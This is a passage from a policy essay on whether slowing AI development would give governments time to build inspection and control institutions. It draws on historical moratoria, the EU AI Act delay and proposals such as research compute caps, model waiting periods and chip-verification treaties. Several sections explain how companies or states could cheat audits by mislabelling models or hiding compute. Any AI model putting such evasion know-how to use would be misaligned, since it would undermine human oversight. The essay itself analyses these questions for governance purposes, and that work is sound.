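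The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since several rely on data from one company. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors. Its forecasts have also been both too fast and too slow. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace the group had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the group's forecasts only slightly. Yet even the group's most aggressive model that month gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's estimate implied for November.

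Other experts have expected a much longer wait. In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined answers put the chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The researchers answered before AI agents could do a day's skilled work, so many would probably name earlier dates now.

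An AI institution that matured as quickly as the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Montreal Protocol would be ready by a 2047 deadline, but one that took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention would not. If the deadline were 2027 or 2028, an institution maturing at any of these rates would be at least nine years late. Whether an institution would be ready in time therefore depends far more on the forecast deadline than on which treaty is used as the model.

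However, neither forecast is directly about the spread of agents. Agents could become too widespread to recall before AI matches top researchers, or governments could remain able to recall them for years afterwards.

### Do institutions mature steadily?

All these comparisons assume that institutions mature at a fairly steady rate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, each of which changes at its own speed. They acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of either, and that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each laboratory publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one, which would at least make the speeds visible.

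But the older institutions matured unevenly. Nuclear inspections changed little for two decades, until the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program led governments to give inspectors new powers within six years. Washington and Moscow had a hotline ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Governments adopted a convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and it took effect a month later.

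Diplomats did some preparation in the quiet years before Chernobyl. The IAEA published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985, which gave negotiators a starting point after the disaster. Governments tend to adopt the easiest measures first after a crisis. They did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports rather than on inspections.

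The response to the Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern so far. Within about two months, governments and companies had agreed on a channel for reporting incidents and a voluntary accord, but not on anything that lets outsiders inspect or punish a laboratory.

If institutions mature mainly in response to crises, extra years help less than they seem to. Suppose that crises serious enough to force reform arrive at random, once every ten years on average. The chance of at least one within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*t*/10), or 18% in two years and 39% in five. But most of these crises would presumably come from AI itself, so slowing AI to half its speed might also halve how often they occur. The chance of a crisis within five years would then be only 22%, the same as in two and a half years at full speed. By the time AI reached a given level of ability, governments would have had no more crises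 to learn from, on average, than without the slowdown.

Extra time is more valuable after a crisis, when governments are willing to act but still have to negotiate, ratify and train inspectors. A slowdown that began then would give governments time for these steps, which are the slowest part of the work, and would help most if officials already had a draft agreement.

The fourth premise is therefore well supported for a treaty with inspectors and penalties, if the deadline is within about ten years. It is weaker for a hotline or an agreement between two governments to shut down particular agents, because either could be working within a year of a serious scare.

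## Does delay produce stronger institutions?

Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to build institutions, and the fifth premise assumes that somebody would. The best evidence comes from technologies that people held back while governments or scientists worked on rules for them.

| Technology | Who held it back | How long | Rules at the end | Did they last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers, voluntarily | 2 years, 1974–1976 | Safety guidelines tied to US research funding | Yes, with many relaxations |
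| Nuclear tests | United States, Britain and Soviet Union | Nearly 3 years, 1958–1961 | None, but a partial ban followed in 1963 | The 1963 ban has lasted |
| Antarctic mining | Antarctic Treaty governments | 14 years, 1977–1991 | Complete ban | Yes |
| New genetically modified (GM) crops | EU governments | Over 5 years, 1998–2004 | Stricter approval, labelling and tracing | Yes |
| Gain-of-function research on viruses | US government, as funder | 3 years, 2014–2017 | Federal review before funding | About 7 years |
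| Deep-sea mining | International Seabed Authority | Since 1994 | Rules for exploring, but none for mining by the 2025 target | – |

Four of the six delays ended with new rules, though some of these were much stronger than others.

### Delays that produced rules

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop making it until a conference had assessed the hazards. Many protested, but every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The conference met seven months later at Asilomar, California, and concluded that research should resume under strict guidelines.

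The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds most medical research, set up an advisory committee in October 1974, before the conference, according to the timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). In the summer of 1976, the NIH issued guidelines that required researchers to match their precautions to the danger. The simplest experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while the riskiest needed airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

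Legislators proposed several laws on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s but passed none. NIH could still enforce its guidelines by withholding funding. It relaxed them as researchers learned that the risks were small. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how NIH exempted some experiments and delegated more of the administration. In 1997 NIH's advisory committee lost its power to approve gene therapy trials. But the guidelines have been the foundation of American biosafety practice for 50 years, according to NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026). NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* describes the draft policy that the agency published in August 2026 to replace them.

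The EU informally stopped approving new GM crops after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The EU adopted those rules in 2003, a year after creating a food safety agency to assess applications, and approved a GM sweetcorn for import in May 2004. The rules are still in force, but they never settled the dispute. Since then the EU has approved many GM crops for import but hardly any for growing.

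The American pause on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious or deadly to study them, produced a weaker institution. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing the riskiest projects before funding them. Reviewers examined only a handful of projects in the first five years and had no power over privately funded laboratories. In 2023, government advisers called for a broader policy. In 2025, President Trump suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again and ordered officials to write new rules.

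In Antarctica, a delay meant to give governments time to write mining rules led to a ban on mining instead. Governments agreed in 1977 to hold off mining while they negotiated, and in 1988 they adopted a convention that would have allowed it under strict controls. France and Australia then refused to sign. In 1991 governments agreed to the ban, which is hard to change before 2048. It has held, but it has hardly been tested, because mining under Antarctic ice would probably lose money.

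### Nuclear tests and the deep sea

The moratorium on nuclear tests began with more preparation than most moratoriums. Scientists from East and West met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and worked out how to detect a secret test. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The day after the scientists finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Negotiations on a permanent ban opened on 31 October.

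The test-ban talks soon stalled over inspections. American negotiators wanted to visit suspicious sites to tell explosions from earthquakes, and Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies. The United States at first wanted about 20 inspections a year, and President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. By then the moratorium had ended, as the Soviet Union had resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and the United States had followed within weeks.

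The rise in nuclear testing in 1962 looks like an overhang, the sudden jump that can come when a slowdown ends. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests that year. The average between 1953 and 1958 was about 39 atmospheric tests a year, although the 1962 figure also includes underground tests.

The treaty of August 1963 came after the Cuban missile crisis and took ten days to negotiate. The negotiations were quick because the treaty left out underground tests and so didn't require inspectors. The United States had first proposed a ban of this kind in 1959, which suggests that the talks during the moratorium were of some use. They gave diplomats a fallback to use once a crisis had made both governments willing. The treaty did not create an international body to detect or rule on breaches.

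Deep-sea mining has been delayed much longer. Under the UN convention on the law of the sea, nobody may mine the seabed beyond national waters without permission from the International Seabed Authority, which began work in 1994. It adopted its first rules for exploration in 2000. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors a mining company, used a clause that gave the authority two years to finish its rules for mining. The authority missed that deadline and then its own target of July 2025. In April 2025 Trump told American officials to speed up mining permits under US law, which they can do because the United States never joined the convention. The delay has prevented commercial mining so far, but a company can now try to bypass the authority by getting a US permit.

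### The EU's postponed AI rules

The EU postponed part of its AI Act in July 2026. Unlike a slowdown of AI, this delayed the rules while AI development continued, but it can still show whether rule-makers use extra time well.

The postponed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The act says what these systems must achieve, and technical standards explain how. A company that follows the official standards can presume it meets the law. According to the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the duties were due to begin.

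The work went slowly partly because the committee has to reach consensus among a large group of members from more than 20 countries, and many of its experts had never drafted a standard before. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies in charge, decided that some drafts could skip the final vote. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reported that critics feared skipping the vote would weaken consensus.

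EU lawmakers postponed the duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), saying that the standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both late. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

One of the missing standards has arrived. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work on an AI system, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. It took legal effect on 14 October, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records, eighteen months after the first deadline. The others were further behind. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed seven more on 10 July:

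- Four were out for public consultation: terminology, cybersecurity, risk management and logging.
- One, on computer vision, had finished its consultation and was heading for another vote.
- Two, on bias and data quality, had yet to reach consultation.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU only gained time and left the act's real problems unsolved. In November the European Ombudsman also criticised how EU standards for AI are developed and asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). It is too early to say the delay achieved nothing, since the standards bodies have another year before the first duties begin. But the postponement contributed little to the one finished standard, which the standards bodies adopted on 12 July,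 three weeks before the original deadline.

Meanwhile, companies can keep releasing high-risk systems, and they can go on selling any design released before the new date without meeting the requirements, as long as they don't change it significantly. Each month of postponement therefore adds to the number of exempt systems. Many AI agents would lose this exemption quickly because companies update them often. Slowing AI itself, as supporters of the fifth premise want, would avoid the problem.

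### Why did some delays work?

Four conditions might explain the difference: a deadline, a body with a mandate to write the rules, a wait that hurts everyone involved, and control over funding.

Mandates cannot explain much of the difference in outcomes, because in all seven cases somebody had one or something close to it. Deadlines do not explain the difference either. The Seabed Authority and the AI standards bodies had the clearest deadlines and missed them, while NIH and the EU's food regulators finished without one. Deadlines may still help. People often set them because a project is already late, and the first AI standard appeared just before one.

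The burden of waiting seems to matter more, but only when the people who bear it cannot avoid it. For each case, the table shows who wanted to go ahead and whether they could do so without new rules.

| Case | Who wanted to go ahead | Could they do so without new rules? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers | Hardly, as most relied on NIH money | Rules in 2 years |
| Gain-of-function research | Researchers | Not with federal money | Weak rules in 3 years |
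| GM crops | Biotechnology companies | No | Rules in over 5 years |
| Nuclear tests | Weapons laboratories and armed forces | Yes, once one government gave in | No agreement |
| Antarctic mining | Almost nobody | In theory | A ban instead of rules |
| Deep-sea mining | Mining companies | Only outside the authority | No mining rules by 2025 |
| EU AI standards | AI companies | Yes | One standard by October 2026 |

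Geneticists disliked waiting. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that at a meeting in 1973 Francis Black of Yale complained that precautions would cost grants and slow cancer research. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later explanation that they also "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Their best way to resume their work was to help write moderate rules. The nuclear laboratories could resume theirs more easily, by persuading their own government to restart testing.

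NIH could enforce its rules by withholding funding, which left researchers little choice but to comply and required no new law or police force. Governments have much less of this power over AI because private investors pay for most frontier development. They would need to control something else that developers cannot do without, such as chips or access to customers.

Deep-sea mining does not fit this pattern neatly. Companies could not mine under the authority's system without new rules, yet the authority did not finish them. The main difference is that many governments were content to wait. By 2025 more than thirty countries wanted a pause or a ban, and the lack of finished rules gave them much of that. The governments that blocked GM crops were also in no hurry, but they had said publicly which rules would satisfy them.

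If this explanation is right, a slowdown in AI should end when particular institutions are working, rather than on a fixed date. Developers who want to go faster would then have a reason to help build those institutions, whereas with a fixed date they could wait.

The same condition can discourage preparation when it postpones rules instead of the technology. The Commission first proposed that companies meet some of the AI Act's high-risk duties six months after it judged the standards ready, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. A company that disliked the duties would have had a reason to keep the standards unfinished, and some ability to do so, because companies help write them. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead.

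### How much do these cases prove?

Past delays provide little evidence about whether delay produces stronger institutions, because there are only a few cases and nobody knows what would have happened without the delays. If pauses made no difference and half of all attempts to write rules succeeded anyway, four or more out of six attempts would still succeed about a third of the time.

Pauses also tend to happen where people already want rules. The five governments that blocked GM crops did so to get labelling laws, which they might have got without a halt. The EU had passed its first law on GM crops in 1990 without one. The researchers who signed Berg's letter were already trying to assess the risks. In both cases, the will to regulate may have produced both the pause and the rules.

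Most of the successes also offer little support for the fifth premise, which requires new institutions that bind competing countries. NIH, the US health department and the EU already had authority over the people they regulated, and used the time to write rules. Of the three international cases, the test moratorium collapsed without a treaty, the Seabed Authority failed to finish its rules on time, and the Antarctic governments agreed on a ban that required them to give up little. On this evidence, a slowdown could well help Washington or Brussels write rules for its own market, but there is much less reason to expect an international inspectorate.

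### Could delay make institutions weaker?

A delay can reduce the pressure on governments to act. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric nuclear tests, which people feared most because of the fallout. Kimball and Boese think this reduced public pressure for a complete ban. Testing continued underground for three more decades. A slowdown that stopped the most alarming AI projects might likewise leave voters with less interest in the agents already in use.

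Delay also gives opponents time to organise. During the test moratorium, critics devised elaborate ways the Soviet Union might cheat, such as testing bombs behind the moon. The talks also stalled for months, partly because new but incorrect American data made underground tests seem much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought.

Reopening a law to change its dates invites changes to the rest of it. When the EU postponed the AI Act's duties, it also narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved machinery under separate rules and weakened a duty to train staff. However, it also strengthened the Act by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

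Slower development may also leave regulators with fewer accidents to learn from. NIH relaxed its DNA guidelines because of what researchers found after they went back to work. Under a complete pause, the agency would have learned little about which precautions were unnecessary. Pacing avoids some of this problem because people keep using agents while institutions develop, and regulators can learn from that use as well as from exercises. Having fewer accidents is also a benefit, since regulators exist partly to prevent serious ones.

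The most serious objection is that a temporary pause may never end. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, observes that governments and scientists tend either to lift moratoria quickly or to turn them into lasting bans. He estimated a 10–50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years without a fixed end date. He gives several reasons why an AI pause might drag on:

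- Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, so a pause that requires proof might last for decades.
- Computing power builds up during a pause, which makes ending it look more dangerous every year.
- People with other motives, such as workers who fear for their jobs, may take over the campaign for the pause.

Barnett also argues that a long pause would need increasingly harsh enforcement. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. If a ban made computer hardware eleven times as expensive, that trend would return the price to its old level within seven to ten years. He thinks a pause lasting more than a few decades might require a global police state, whose damage to institutions could outlast the pause.

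His main example of drift is German nuclear power, but it is poor evidence that a neutral pause turns into a ban by itself. Germany passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and weakened it only months before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. After the accident, the government suspended its plan to keep reactors running longer and shut the oldest ones for three months. Those reactors never reopened. Parliament voted that summer to close all the others by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. The moratorium brought back a policy that already had long-standing support.

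The nuclear test moratorium, which Barnett also counts among those that became permanent, collapsed, and the record year of testing came between the moratorium and the treaty. Antarctica would have been a better example. Governments agreed not to mine there until they had rules for it, then decided against mining after the rules were ready. GM crops also partly support him, since the EU's legal halt ended but its farmers still grow few of them.

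Barnett is mainly worried about a pause that lasts until somebody proves that AI is safe, which is a condition from the alignment case. Supporters of the institutional case for a slowdown have one good reply, which is that their condition is easier to check. Governments can test whether an inspectorate finds agents hidden on purpose, or whether a hosting firm shuts down an agent within an hour of an order. An institution can pass such tests while the alignment problem remains unsolved.

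Even so, people can argue endlessly over whether an institution has passed a readiness test, and those who want AI stopped for good would have a reason to fail it. Governments could set a date on which the slowdown lapses unless they vote to extend it. That would make an indefinite slowdown less likely, but developers would again have a reason to stall, since the slowdown could end without the institutions being built. Governments have to decide which of these risks worries them more.

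### The 2023 open letter

No leading laboratory paused after the 2023 open letter, which called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk, who signed it, announced his own AI company that July.

Governments can evidently set up new institutions without a pause, because they did so in 2023. That October, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government. In November, the month of the Bletchley Declaration, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes. But these institutions could not compel developers to stop, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so they were far from the mature institutions the fifth premise requires.

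The letter may have contributed to the governments' response, since it also called for regulators, audits and liability rules. Its effect is hard to tell because ChatGPT had become hugely popular a few months earlier, and that popularity could have prompted both the letter and the response. The EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT or the letter.

Nobody knows what a real pause would have added. A six-month pause starting in March 2023 would have ended in September, before Britain or the United States had announced its institute. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He is writing mainly about alignment research, but inspectors would have had the same difficulty with so few working agents to inspect. They would have far more to learn from in 2026, although six months is only a quarter of the time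 geneticists and NIH needed to produce their guidelines.

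## Can a slowdown hold without the coordination it is meant to buy?

A slowdown long enough to build an international inspectorate would have to last years. Companies and countries are unlikely to hold back that long while their rivals carry on, so the slowdown seems to need rules that bind every serious competitor. But the slowdown was meant to give governments time to create those rules. If this objection is right, the fifth premise is circular, because governments would need the coordination before they had time to build it.

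Supporters can reply that a slowdown can be arranged in steps. A small step that outsiders can check might gain a few months, which people could use to prepare a larger step that gains a year, and so on. This works only if each step gains enough time to prepare the next.

### How long can one group hold back alone?

Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and stop work completely. If the Chinese companies keep their usual pace, they will reach any given level of ability nine months after the Americans would have, and they will reach it on the same date if the Americans only slow down. A group that slows down alone can therefore delay a dangerous ability by no more than its lead over the nearest outsider.

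Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says the leading American companies are usually no more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. If every country joined, the remaining danger would be secret projects, and the AI Futures Project thinks one would need more than ten years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

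| Who slows down | Who could catch up | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | Another American company | A few months |
| All American companies | A Chinese company | 6 to 12 months |
| The United States and China | A company elsewhere | About 2 years |
| Every country | A secret project | Over 10 years |

The weakest step is the one from American rules to a deal with China. It has to happen within 6 to 12 months, but Astral Codex Ten expects the technology for the two countries to monitor each other's data centres to be ready in one to two years.

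The table assumes that outsiders keep up their pace. One reason to doubt this is that Chinese companies learn partly by training on the outputs of American models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy or steal.

The United States also has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that this gives a leading American company about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The American company could then work at 53% of full speed and still keep its lead. At that pace, five years of progress would take nine and a half years, and China would not have to agree to the slowdown.

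If that estimate were right and American companies worked almost twice as fast, their lead should have grown steadily, yet the best Chinese models are still only months behind. Copying could explain why the lead hasn't grown, in which case slower American progress would slow China too. But nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on copying, and Parrack's argument also fails if China gets enough chips despite American export controls.

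### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan of September 2026 is the best-known attempt to proceed by steps. It has three:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
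3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

A company can take the first step without anyone else's consent. Anthropic committed to it immediately and had begun working with evaluators by November. The first step also makes the second easier, because evaluators inside a rival company could provide the evidence of restraint that players in the middle row of Grace's game need.

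The second step is harder. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In his November essay he therefore outlined a law with five elements:

- companies assess the risks of each new frontier model
- government agencies or licensed organisations test it
- evaluators work inside every frontier company
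- a speed limit keeps AI from building its own successors without people
- the government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable

This was still an outline rather than a bill. The third step had produced the hotline with China but no limit on what either country builds.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) objects that Amodei hardly mentions international coordination in November and seems to think a domestic slowdown would be nearly enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a similar complaint about the second step. It calls for a UN process on verification and for a body representing more than one bloc to certify the most dangerous systems.

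The disagreement is partly about what the time would be used for. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. American companies might be able to gain a year without China's help. Alignment researchers could use that year, and their findings could be useful even if no other country slowed down. An international institution needs other countries to join, so the circularity objection weakens the case for slowing down to build institutions more than the case for slowing down to do alignment research.

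### Waiting periods before a model helps build its successor

Companies use their newest models to help develop the next ones. Under a waiting period, a company could finish a new model and perhaps sell it, but its researchers would have to keep using older models for AI research until the wait ended. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first for any model significantly more capable than its predecessors, and would let an agency extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary 14-day wait.

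Auditors could use company records of which model worked on each research task to check compliance with a waiting period. A company could cheat by mislabelling a model or by doing the work on computers the auditors don't know about. It could also avoid the wait legally by making many improvements, each too small to trigger one. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes waits that apply only inside the company from those that also apply to its customers. If customers can use the model immediately, a rival AI company could use it for research.

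Lifland estimated the effects with a computer model in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The delay to white-collar automation is longer in both cases, presumably because AI would be improving faster by then, so an AI model of the same age would be further out of date.

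These estimates assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every model improvement, even small ones. Lifland calls that generous, and Amodei's version would cover fewer models. The figures are also medians of wide ranges, so the real delay could easily be much shorter or longer.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its files. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" for a company in a close race. Lifland calculates that it postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both could be right, because releasing a product six weeks late can cost a company a lot of sales while its researchers keep running experiments and improving the models it already has.

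### A cap on computing power for AI research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes towards making AI more capable. In its example, a company's share for this research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company keeps all its chips and could earn more from them, which might make the limit easier to accept.

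Verification has four stages:

1. The company records every job its chips do, including who started it, how long it ran and what data it used.
2. AI systems and people sort the jobs into research that makes AI more capable and everything else. Work that serves both safety and capability counts as capability research.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes some randomly chosen projects that it put in the second group.
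4. An outside auditor checks the records.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, acknowledge that this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They worry most about research done on computers outside the audited system and research falsely labeled as other work. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra safeguards. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% for research could be using 21%, which is two-fifths more than a 15% cap allows.

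Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by a year. They don't expect that to be enough and want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable. This is the clearest form of the stepwise reply. elifland and romeo would ideally combine the cap, which slows research immediately, with a waiting period, whose effects build up later.

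### Months of delay and years of negotiation

The Montreal Protocol, the fastest of the four successful institutions compared earlier, took about three years to go from signature to its first working penalties. The table compares the estimated delays with those three years.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Share of three years |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one training run by six weeks | 2–3 days | Under 0.5% |
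| Waiting 14 days | 2–4 weeks | 1–3% |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | 2–5 months | 6–14% |
| Capping research at 15% of computing power | About a year | 33% |

None of these measures gains even as much time as passed after signature, let alone the years of bargaining before it. But the delay adds to whatever time governments already have, so the comparison is a little unfair. If they had two years and needed three, one more year would be enough. Governments can also do some things within months, as they did after Chernobyl.

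The months gained by a slowdown would be more useful if officials had already prepared for them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that researching verification now would reduce the cost of later agreements and the security worries they raise. The American think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Governments could then use a year's delay to test equipment and negotiate its use, rather than to invent it.

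### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a more ambitious slowdown, in which superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives only in 2040. The scenario shows what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects of them. Its main proposal, Plan A, works roughly as follows:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop racing, declare their AI chips and temporarily stop training new models.
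2. They trace other existing chips through sales records and take joint control of the supply of new ones.
3. They put the chips in data centres that each side's inspectors can audit.
4. Training resumes. Companies publish their research, so that other countries can see what they are doing and object.
5. Both governments raise a shared limit on AI abilities in stages. They hold it at the level of the most gifted people from the mid-2030s, until they are confident that they can go further safely.

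Chips are well suited to inspection. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because frontier developers cannot do without it. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a power station produces. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

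AI 2040 Plan A assumes that the United States and China will each hide as many computers as they can. To punish leaving the deal, it would put new Chinese data centres in Canada and new American ones in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country could then seize or destroy the other's newest computers, or force the other to destroy them. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports the project's argument that building these centres makes sense only if the threat to destroy them is reliable, verification works and secret projects are a serious danger.

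Plan A is still open to the circularity objection, because it begins with the deal. The scenario assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, then considers whether China would agree. It also dates the deal to 2029, while the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, or in 2028 if a research cap delayed it by a year. Governments would have to reach the deal sooner or use several of the smaller measures in the meantime.

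### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want a halt that could last for decades. Their draft agreement limits the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

- **Below 10²² operations:** anyone may train a model.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- **Above 10²⁴:** nobody may train a model.

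The upper limit is about 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Running continuously at half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the upper limit.

The agreement would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier. To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They worry about countries outside the agreement and secret state projects inside it. Members would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

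In one respect, a complete halt can work with less mature institutions than a gentle slowdown can. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, explains that the monitoring equipment isn't ready, so a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Inspectors and satellites could help check that the data centres were off, but governments would need the monitoring equipment to turn them back on without allowing training. Governments could therefore start a strict halt before their verification was mature, but the harm to everyone who uses AI would be enormous.

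MIRI also tries to avoid the circularity by moving in steps, with a staged version of its draft agreement that starts with transparency and measures to build trust. Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the will for the full agreement, but hope that leaders will become willing once they understand the danger. Their plan therefore depends more on people changing their minds than on each step giving time to prepare the next.

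Most of the conditions for ending the halt, such as a research field with a long record of solving alignment problems, come from concerns about alignment. The conditions also include strong controls on proliferation and an AI project under worldwide monitoring, both of which would need mature institutions.

### Progress that escapes the controls

All these plans control chips better than they control ideas. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, supports trying hard to build the ability to slow down. But he warns that algorithmic research, the search for ways to train better models on the same chips, is harder to monitor than access to chips. Each improvement lets people do more with the chips that have escaped control.

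Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and about two after the second to give the same protection. After three years, even a single chip would be too many. Breakthroughs can reduce the computing power needed much faster. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, delivered roughly two years of progress at once. This is why MIRI's agreement would ban some research as well as large training runs.

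The same arithmetic matters for Plan A. If one country hid 1.5% of the chips and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after about four years the hidden chips could do as much as all the chips could at the start. The AI Futures Project's figure of more than ten years assumes that companies would have less reason to look for better algorithms because they would have to share what they found. A secret project could also read the published research, so governments would have to be confident that publication slowed discovery more than it helped cheats.

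Unused chips and ideas can also build up openly during a slowdown, creating an overhang. Carlsmith worries about how companies suddenly putting them to use would affect a society that has had no chance to adapt. The jump in nuclear testing in 1962 is a possible precedent.

The size of the overhang depends on the design of the slowdown. A waiting period leaves a small overhang, since models only two or three months newer become available for research when it ends. Under a research cap, a company that had cut research from 66% of its computing power to 15% could reverse the cut overnight and have more than four times as much computing power for research. Plan A creates a much larger overhang by building data centres throughout the slowdown, so the credibility of the threat to destroy them matters a great deal.

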